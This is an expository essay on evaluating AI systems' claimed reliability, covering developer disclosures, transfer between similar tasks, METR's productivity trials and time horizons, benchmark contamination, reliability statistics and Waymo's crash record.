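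In 2025, METR obtained some information from Anthropic that companies seldom volunteer. METR asked how Anthropic had checked its monitoring systems, whether training might have affected the honesty of the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower about the report. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's conclusions. Specific answers are easier to prove false than general statements about safety, so lying in them is riskier for a company. But METR couldn't publish the answers, which removed some of this benefit, because a former employee who knew that one was wrong would never have seen it.

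### What makes a report more credible

Evaluators can reasonably give different weights to different claims in the same report. Anthropic had little reason to invent an eleven-month failure of its own filters, so outsiders can accept with almost no doubt that it happened. The company's finding of no clear misuse serves its own interest and deserves the usual caution. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi gives the company credit for alarming disclosures it didn't have to make, provided that it isn't leaving out the worst. This condition matters because a company can admit small faults to seem candid about large ones.

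Evaluators can't always tell whether a developer has more to gain from overstating its progress or understating it. When Anthropic described the pace of its research, it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Faster progress might have appealed to investors, but it would also have given regulators, and Anthropic under its own safety policy, a reason for stricter precautions. An evaluator who assumes that AI companies always exaggerate their models' abilities would have corrected the August report in the wrong direction.

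Details make a developer's report more useful if someone can check them. A hospital can test almost nothing in the claim "Our agent is 98% accurate." But suppose the vendor adds that the figure comes from 1,000 calls the agent made in March, using version 4.1 and no human help, and that a call counted as a success only if the right appointment was in the calendar an hour later. The hospital can then ask for the recordings and score 50 of them itself. A dishonest vendor could make up these details too, but each false detail would make it more likely to be caught.

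How much the risk of exposure deters a developer depends on the penalty. If a false claim would bring in $10 million in sales and has a 5% chance of being exposed, a developer that cares only about money will lie unless exposure would cost it more than $200 million. If spot checks raise the chance of exposure to 50%, a penalty of just over $20 million is enough. A modest programme of direct tests can therefore improve reports even on matters the evaluator never tests, as long as the developer can't predict what will be checked.

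A warranty works even if the buyer can't prove that the vendor lied. Suppose the vendor agrees to pay the hospital $50 for every call the agent mishandles, and the hospital expects 100,000 calls a year. The vendor would pay about $100,000 a year if the agent succeeds 98% of the time, and about $500,000 if it succeeds 90% of the time. A vendor that knows the true figure is 90% will refuse or raise its price. A vendor that mistakenly believes it is 98% will sign, and the hospital will at least receive compensation. Grossman's original argument covered warranties for this reason. Warranties suit frequent, countable errors like double bookings much better than a rare catastrophe, which might bankrupt the vendor before it paid anyone.

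A developer's past accuracy is the best guide when available, but the record should cover the same kind of claim as the one being evaluated. A vendor may count its calls correctly every year and still misjudge whether its safeguards are on. Before signing, the hospital could ask last year's buyers for the figures the vendor gave them at the time and compare those with what the buyers' own staff have since recorded. The hospital should choose which buyers to ask, since the vendor will probably suggest its most satisfied customers.

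## Whether success on similar tasks predicts success on a new one

The buyers the hospital contacts will often have used the agent for other tasks. One may use it to book vaccinations and another to cancel physiotherapy appointments, while the hospital wants it to book scans. The relevance of their experience depends on how similar the tasks are, which is much harder to judge for a learned system than for a person.

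If an accountant passes a hard tax exam, a client can safely assume that she can fill in a simple tax return, because people usually learn the easy parts of a subject on the way to the hard ones. But an AI model learns from whatever its training contained, which may include thousands of worked exam answers and very few examples of some simpler task. This is probably part of why a model can reach gold-medal standard in mathematics and still miscount coffee mugs.

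Booking scans is similar enough to booking vaccinations that a receptionist who does the latter could learn it in an afternoon. But booking a scan may also involve checking for a referral, asking about metal implants and finding a room with the right machine. An agent that has only booked vaccinations has never had to do these things, so its record contains no evidence of how well it would do them, however many vaccinations it has booked.

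### Why sound studies may not add up

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls this the problem of projectibility, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An inference from observed cases to new ones is projectible if there is good reason to expect the pattern to continue. Goodman pointed out that the same observations can fit rival patterns. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the theory that emeralds are green equally as well as the theory that they are "grue", meaning that those examined before some future date are green and the rest are blue. Nobody believes the second theory, but the observations so far don't rule it out.

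A model's test scores can have more than one explanation. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant documents attached. It may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering questions from documents that someone else has found. Both explanations fit every score, so a thousand more questions of the same type wouldn't show which is right. Evaluators would need to see how the model does when a lawyer asks it to find the current law itself.

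Reynolds mainly argues that a chain of such inferences can fail even when every study behind it is sound. A firm might reason that a model did well on a benchmark, so a product built on it will write good drafts, so drafts that a lawyer has checked will be very good, so the firm can use the product. Different people often supply the evidence for different steps.

To find where the steps don't connect, Reynolds describes the start and end of each one by the system, the cases it faced, the conditions, the outcome and the period. One step can build on another only if the end of the earlier step matches the start of the later one in all five, or if someone has evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

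Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions on a legal benchmark that supplies the relevant documents. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches a legal database. Both results could be correct, yet a fifth of the final memos would still have a serious gap if the product missed the most important case on 20% of requests. The benchmark didn't test search, and the lawyers were looking for invented citations, not missing ones.

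A chain can also fail when all five things match. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors on average across several systems. The systems with the highest benchmark scores might mostly leave out cases, which is much harder to notice than the citations that weaker systems invent. Reviewers would then catch far fewer than 90% of the highest-scoring systems' errors.

Something close to the first failure has happened with legal research tools. Vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues (2025), which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

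### A law firm's test of two similar jobs

In Reynolds's invented example, an Ontario law firm wants an AI product to draft employment law memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice an employer must give. The developer of the underlying model reports a high score for legal reasoning.

The firm freezes the product's configuration and tests the product on 200 past requests of each kind. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the authorities each memo should cite. Other lawyers then review the drafts under the firm's written procedure. The firm also runs every request a second time with irrelevant but similar-looking cases near the top of the search results. It decides in advance to approve a use only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect and no final memo in the test cites a source that can't be found.

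| Request | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on final rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

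These made-up numbers aren't evidence about real products, but they show that results may differ greatly between tasks that share a label such as "employment law". The drafts in the two ordinary conditions had similar defect rates, 19% and 26%. Most of the gap in the final memos came from the lawyers' review, which reduced the number of defective memos by 97% for termination clauses and 65% for notice periods. Testing the product without the lawyers would not have measured the effect of that review.

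The firm's results don't confirm the developer's benchmark either. The firm tested only one product, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and can't explain why some failed. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the local test makes the benchmark unnecessary for the firm's decision. The firm would have to try several products on the same requests to find out whether benchmark scores predict defects.

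No single party could supply all the evidence for the full chain. The developer knows which build it tested, with which prompts and tools, and how the model did on each question, and it can warn buyers of changes. The buyer knows what requests it receives, can sample them from its logs, and sees which errors its staff catch and which reach clients. An independent evaluator can test the model and the workflow, but can't tell from a product's name which model it contains or how a particular firm uses it. If one party withholds information, Reynolds would leave the claim conditional or unsupported instead of assuming that nothing differs.

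An evaluator who applied these requirements strictly might never use a record from elsewhere, because the new case always differs in some way. Reynolds accepts that support comes in degrees, but rejects any single score for it and offers no general estimate of how much a given difference weakens it. To estimate this, evaluators need to measure how well results on some tasks predict results on others.

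### Measuring how alike two tasks are

Exam designers have long used item response theory, which places test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties on a single scale. In its simplest version:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 12% chance at difficulty 4. Statisticians estimate ability and difficulty from a table showing which models got which questions right. They can then predict how a model will do on a question it hasn't tried, if other models have.

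This doesn't help the hospital much if no model has tried its scan bookings. The formula also assumes that whatever is hard for one test-taker is hard for all, which may stop being true when a new kind of model arrives. Reynolds notes that such analyses hold only for the systems and questions studied.

METR avoids the problem of unknown difficulty by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It fits a similar curve to a model's successes and failures, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The curve predicts averages much better than single tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent based on GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about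 a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve is also less useful at the edge of what METR has tested, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks at the time couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

Length is only one thing that can make a task hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for 18 scales, covering demands such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular fields, and had an AI model use them to rate questions from 63 tasks. For each of 15 models, they then trained a program to predict from these ratings whether the model would get a question right. Because the ratings describe the question itself, the method can make predictions for a task that no model has tried.

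Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure should be compared with each model's success rate, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. Predictions were less accurate for tasks and benchmarks that the program hadn't trained on, but these were also where the ratings had their largest advantage over predictions based on the wording of the questions.

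Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) reported a similar drop in *100 Instances Is All You Need*. They tested a new model on a small set of questions and used older models' results to predict how it would do on others. For familiar kinds of question, this worked about as well as a predictor trained on the new model's results across the full set. For unfamiliar kinds, all the methods did worse and none was clearly best. The models in both studies are now old, so the drop on unfamiliar questions is more informative than the exact accuracy.

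Models that do well on one test mostly do well on others. Reynolds cites Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, meaning that much of the variation followed a single overall ranking. But such patterns can change quickly. In a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, Krakauer (2026) found that one dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. Jung and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on psychological questionnaires with their behaviour in matched tasks and found that, for sexism and racism, the two sets of results ranked the models in opposite directions.

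Even when success rates on two tasks are highly correlated, predicting one from the other can leave substantial error. Suppose agents' success rates at booking scans have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If these rates correlate at 0.8 with success rates at booking vaccinations, knowing an agent's vaccination record reduces the typical prediction error from 5 points to 3. With a correlation of 0.5, the error is still 4.3 points. An evaluator could use this remaining error to decide how much to discount success on similar tasks.

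### How people make the same inference

Most buyers judge AI systems informally, by seeing what a system can do and guessing what else it could do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent, predictable ways, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes had led people to trust them on questions they would get wrong.

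Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, traced part of the error to people judging AI systems by what humans find difficult. Participants took failure on a task people find easy as strong evidence that a system was bad overall, and success on a task people find hard as strong evidence that it was good. Both inferences can be wrong about a model, even though they are sensible about a colleague. These experiments used models that are long out of date, but people's habits of judgement have probably changed less than the models.

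Someone who uses AI at work every day might be expected to judge better. METR's best-known experiment suggests that this is not necessarily so.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Laboratory studies had found that AI made programmers much faster. In one, by Peng and colleagues, developers building a very basic web server worked 56% faster with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI would also speed up real work.

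Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the random assignment, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into several small ones.

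| Source | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

After the study, the developers believed that AI would cut a 100-minute job to 80 minutes, but the measured effect would lengthen it to 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even at 2% the developers' estimate would be off by 22 percentage points.

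Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, unlike a basic web server. The trial also measured people working with AI, so it doesn't show that the models couldn't have done the tasks alone. Still, it gives evaluators strong reason not to treat users' impressions as a track record. If the hospital asks last year's buyers whether the agent saves their staff time, it should also ask how they measured the time saved.

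METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and it did not reproduce the slowdown. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced completion times by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both intervals included no effect, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

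METR considers these estimates unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on other things while an agent was running.

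Holding back tasks from a trial can greatly distort its result. Suppose all tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 75% of the time on three tasks in ten and 5% on the rest. The average saving is 26%. If developers hold back two-thirds of the high-saving tasks, the measured saving will be only 14%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) accordingly concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, probably by more than the raw data indicate.

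Developers may have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample. This is one person's reanalysis of data that METR itself distrusts, but it suggests that users can be better at ranking tasks by how much AI will help than at estimating the size of the benefit.

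### The gap between benchmarks and real work in 2026

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that uses automated tests to check each fix. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 fixes by AI agents and a sample of human fixes that the projects had adopted, without telling them which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

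METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what AI can do, because the agents had one attempt and none of the feedback that human contributors usually get. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But the figure depended heavily on what counted as success, as with Epic's sepsis model.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems or solutions in training. Success on a benchmark predicts little about new work when its tasks are too similar to what a model has already seen.

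OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has since reported data on requests the company's own researchers made to AI agents. It used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

In a November update, OpenAI reported how often its AI agents completed tasks without human help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the rise, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia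 artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes.

Success on one task can be a poor guide to success on another that seems similar. In the same data, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 35% of requests to launch one. A manager who had watched the agents monitor runs for a month might well have let them launch one.

In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared this kind of data with benchmark horizons. Naam calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

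Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, the gap would shrink to between three and four times. The 80% threshold is also hard to reach in real work, where some requests are vague or impossible. If 15% of requests can't succeed, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for this, but the right adjustment is uncertain.

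In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. Witkin draws partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. For example, METR's tasks can be scored automatically, they involve no other agents, and mistakes in them rarely have lasting consequences. This criticism is too strong, because success on real tasks at OpenAI rose a great deal in seven months. Benchmarks correctly indicated the direction of progress, even though they were a poor guide to the level of success on real tasks.

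Measures of output suggest larger gains, though they are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex software without AI. By these estimates, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days.

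An evaluator can expect a model that is much better on programming benchmarks to be better at real programming too, but shouldn't assume it will succeed at the same rate at work. There is much less evidence on whether benchmark results predict performance in jobs such as answering a hospital's phones.

### When a similar-task record deserves weight

A record from another task is most useful when the two tasks make the same demands, and the hospital can often check this by breaking the record down. The second hospital's agent handled 190 of 200 vaccination calls correctly. Suppose 40 of those callers changed their minds halfway through, and the agent got 36 of those calls right (90%), compared with 154 of the other 160 (96%). If half of the first hospital's callers change their minds, the first hospital should expect a success rate of about 93% rather than the overall 95%. This correction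 works only for demands that appear in the record, so it can't account for referral checks, which no vaccination call required.

The record should also come from the same version of the agent in a similar set-up, with the same booking software, instructions and amount of help from staff. The callers should be similar too, because people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool in many ways. Schwartz and Waters (2026) call this "user entropy" in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, a white paper for their own testing programme. A hospital with many elderly callers can't assume that it will get the same results as a student clinic.

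If the vendor has updated the agent, an unchanged average score isn't enough to show that the old record still applies. Reynolds cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the overall score moved by less than one point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. Gains on some questions had cancelled out losses on others. An update could similarly improve the agent's results for some callers and worsen them for others, so the hospital should ask for results by type of call.

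Failures can be more informative than the success rate. The second hospital's agent mishandled ten calls, and the first hospital should ask what went wrong in each. If most of them involved parents booking for two children at once, the problem may hardly matter for scans. If the agent kept mishearing dates of birth, the hospital should expect the same trouble, because patients also give their date of birth when they book scans. If nobody can explain the failures, the hospital has little reason to assume that the failure rate will stay at 5% in a new job.

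A few trials of the new task can be more informative than a long record on similar ones. METR's results for GPT-5 illustrate this, if we assume that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks with mixed results. Someone who knows only a task's length would then give the agent a 50% chance of success. One success on that task should raise their estimate for the next attempt to 83%, and one failure should lower it to 17%.

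The hospital can use such trials to test whatever the record doesn't cover. If it makes 30 calls that all require a referral check, and the errors are independent, it has a 96% chance of exposing a fault that affects one such call in ten. It will probably miss much rarer faults. If two of the 30 calls fail for the same reason, the hospital should test that part of the job separately instead of relying on the vaccination record.

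## What operating records of deployed systems can establish

Thirty test calls can expose a fault that affects one call in ten, but some faults are acceptable only if they are thousands of times rarer. If the scheduling agent sometimes reads out one patient's appointments to another, the hospital needs to know whether this happens once in 10,000 calls or once in 10 million. Running enough test calls to find out would cost too much, but the hospitals that bought the agent last year may already have handled enough calls with it to show how often this happens.

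### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes this mistake with probability p on each call, whatever happened on the others. The chance of n calls in a row without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper limit on p, an evaluator looks for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a million sessions without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 failures per million, which is 3,000 failures a day for a service that handles a billion sessions a day.

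A long operating record is still useful evidence after one failure. With no failures in n calls, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. One failure raises it to about 4.7/n, and a second to about 6.3/n. A vendor that reports one failure in a million calls, and can describe it, is probably a safer choice than one that reports none and can't say how it looked for failures.

The rule assumes that failures are independent, but they often come in runs. If a clinic's records get scrambled one morning, the agent may misidentify every caller until someone notices. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by adding a second unknown, the chance that one failure follows another. If failures come in runs of ten on average, the same failure rate produces only a tenth as many separate runs, so a clean record is more likely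 to occur by luck, and the limit rises from 3/n to about 30/n.

### Systems that should almost never fail

The best-known reliability requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is less excessive than it may sound, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that only just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*).

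Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the odds of another 1,000 are even. For even odds of a billion more, the program would have to run for a billion hours without failing, about 114,000 years for a single copy.

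Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see a single copy fail, and 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

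Other evidence helps less than evaluators might hope. If a developer's last nine products all met such a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini's method gives the next one a 91% chance (10/11) of meeting it, provided it really is similar. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In a command-and-control system they analysed, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

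Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in a 2016 report for RAND, a research organisation. Driving in the United States causes about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do so (quoted in Smith, 2018, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*).

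AI services gather experience much faster than aircraft or cars, since every copy of a model has the same weights and a million users can supply a million hours of evidence in an hour. But the number of people exposed to a fault grows at the same rate. A billion sessions without a failure would put an upper limit of 3 per billion on a service's failure rate. If the service handles a billion sessions a day, that could still mean three failures a day.

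### Conservative Bayesian inference

A 95% upper limit does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true failure rate is below it. To calculate that probability, an evaluator needs a prior, an estimate of how likely each possible failure rate was before the record came in. Few evaluators could defend a complete prior, but the hospital might be able to defend a single point on it, such as "We are 80% confident that the agent misidentifies at most one caller in 100,000, because an ordinary program checks the date of birth and we have inspected that program."

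Conservative Bayesian inference works from a partial statement of prior beliefs. It searches all the priors that fit the statement for the one that gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes the method and applies it to driverless cars.

With a clean record, that prior is easy to find. Suppose the evaluator has defended a confidence of θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than some larger limit b. The least favourable prior places all of the θ exactly at ε, where a good system would be least likely to produce a clean record. It places the rest just above b, where an unacceptable system would be most likely to produce one. After n clean uses, the worst-case confidence in the claim is:

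θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

The table shows the hospital's worst-case confidence that the agent misidentifies no more than one caller in 10,000, for three levels of initial confidence that it misidentifies no more than one in 100,000.

| Clean calls | Initial confidence 80% | Initial confidence 50% | Initial confidence 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 71% | 21% |
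| 30,000 | 98% | 94% | 62% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

If a system handles 30,000 calls without a failure, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at one in 10,000. Yet an evaluator who started out sceptical might be only 62% confident that the rate is below that limit. After 100,000 calls without a failure, the evaluator's initial view hardly affects the conclusion.

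The method gives much less support to stricter claims. If the hospital claims that the rate is at most one in 100,000, the figure in its initial statement, no number of clean calls will raise its worst-case confidence above 80%, because the least favourable prior now puts the good systems exactly at the limit and the bad ones just above it, where their records would look the same. To exceed 80%, the hospital would have to defend a further assumption. If it could also justify an even chance that the fault doesn't exist, 300,000 clean calls would raise its confidence from 80% to 98%.

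The initial 80% may be as much of a guess as a discount factor would be, but colleagues can challenge one number much more easily than a whole curve.

Poor data can mislead even an evaluator who is cautious about the prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that logs with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an evaluator tries to use them conservatively. In the paper's example, a monitor in a driverless car either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Over 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses two hazards. If the log recorded only "four failures", an evaluator couldn't tell whether the monitor had intervened needlessly four times or missed four hazards.

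When the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, when a receptionist at the hospital takes over a call from the scheduling agent, the record doesn't show whether the agent would have handled it correctly.

### The record of driverless cars

Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo has the best-documented operating record of any AI system that can kill people. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also reports that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer involving any injury. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 the company would have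 expected from human drivers. Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 92% at the end of 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 85% for the company's peer-reviewed study of more than 56 million miles.

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years, operators had to report even tiny bumps to the federal government, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read every incident description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met or might have met that standard, a rate 68% below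 that of human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human one, but it was based on only two qualifying crashes, so it is almost no evidence about Waymo's safety there. The overall result is much firmer, because the 68% gap would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it reported.

The estimated benefit depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's page lists 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues list 1.27. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for unreported crashes and for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the wider urban area without those adjustments. They also covered an earlier period and left out minor Waymo injuries that they thought nobody would have reported. The injury crash rate for Waymo's cars is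 about 90% lower than the human rate in the first comparison and about 76% lower in the second. An evaluator can be confident that these cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but much less confident about the exact percentage.

Part of the difference in injuries has nothing to do with driving, because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes and there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its reduction in crashes where an airbag goes off is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes, and airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Insurance claims depend less on what the operator chooses to report, since people hurt by a car have their own reasons to file. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer claims for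 bodily injury than for the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. However, the insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

Outsiders can check much of this record. They can compare Waymo's list of crashes with the federal files, repeat the calculations and substitute their own benchmark for human drivers. But Waymo itself supplies the mileage and the crash descriptions.

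Deaths are harder to assess. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven just under the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and at more than 4 million miles a week they would have passed it in July. But the calculation requires that nobody die in those miles, and even then it shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a precise comparison. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to make a statistical claim about deaths.

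### Missing miles and missing incidents

Most operators' records can't even be used to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues could calculate one only for Waymo, because the other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage and no national rule requires them to. A company with 50 crashes may be much safer than one with 10 if it drove a hundred times as far. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues that regulators' incident files are useful for spotting problems but aren't enough on their own to compare companies' safety. California's older reports on human takeovers during tests did include mileage, but each company chose its own cars, routes and testing strategy, so a low takeover rate could reflect a good system or easy streets.

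Waymo's record can't substitute for the missing records of other systems. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's early driverless cars in San Francisco had a lower crash rate than human drivers, while Cruise's had a significantly higher one. A buyer who judged Cruise by the record of driverless cars as a group would have underestimated its crash rate.

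*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. A smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes involved a single vehicle or a car turning across another's path. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, while human-driven cars did both equally often. These results suggest which kinds of crashes driverless cars are good at avoiding, but they don't show how often driverless cars crash.

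Jang also found that the files can easily mislead researchers. Waymo marks its driverless trips as having no operator, while Cruise marked its own as having a remote one, so a researcher who filtered the 2021–2024 data for "none" would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from any other company. The companies also write the crash descriptions, and their wording seems to affect how readers assign blame. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but an AI model that read only the descriptions recognised this in seven of them.

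Even accurate mileage data can be the wrong denominator for a failure rate. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Atlanta's schools counted six cases between May and November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Dividing those six cases by millions of miles would understate how often the cars fail when they meet a stopped school bus, because most of those miles contain none. Evaluators need the number of stopped buses the cars met, which someone would have to count. Likewise, if only 2,000 of the agent's million calls came from people pretending to be someone else, a perfect record against impostors puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/2,000, or about one in 670. Dividing by all the calls would give about one in 330,000.

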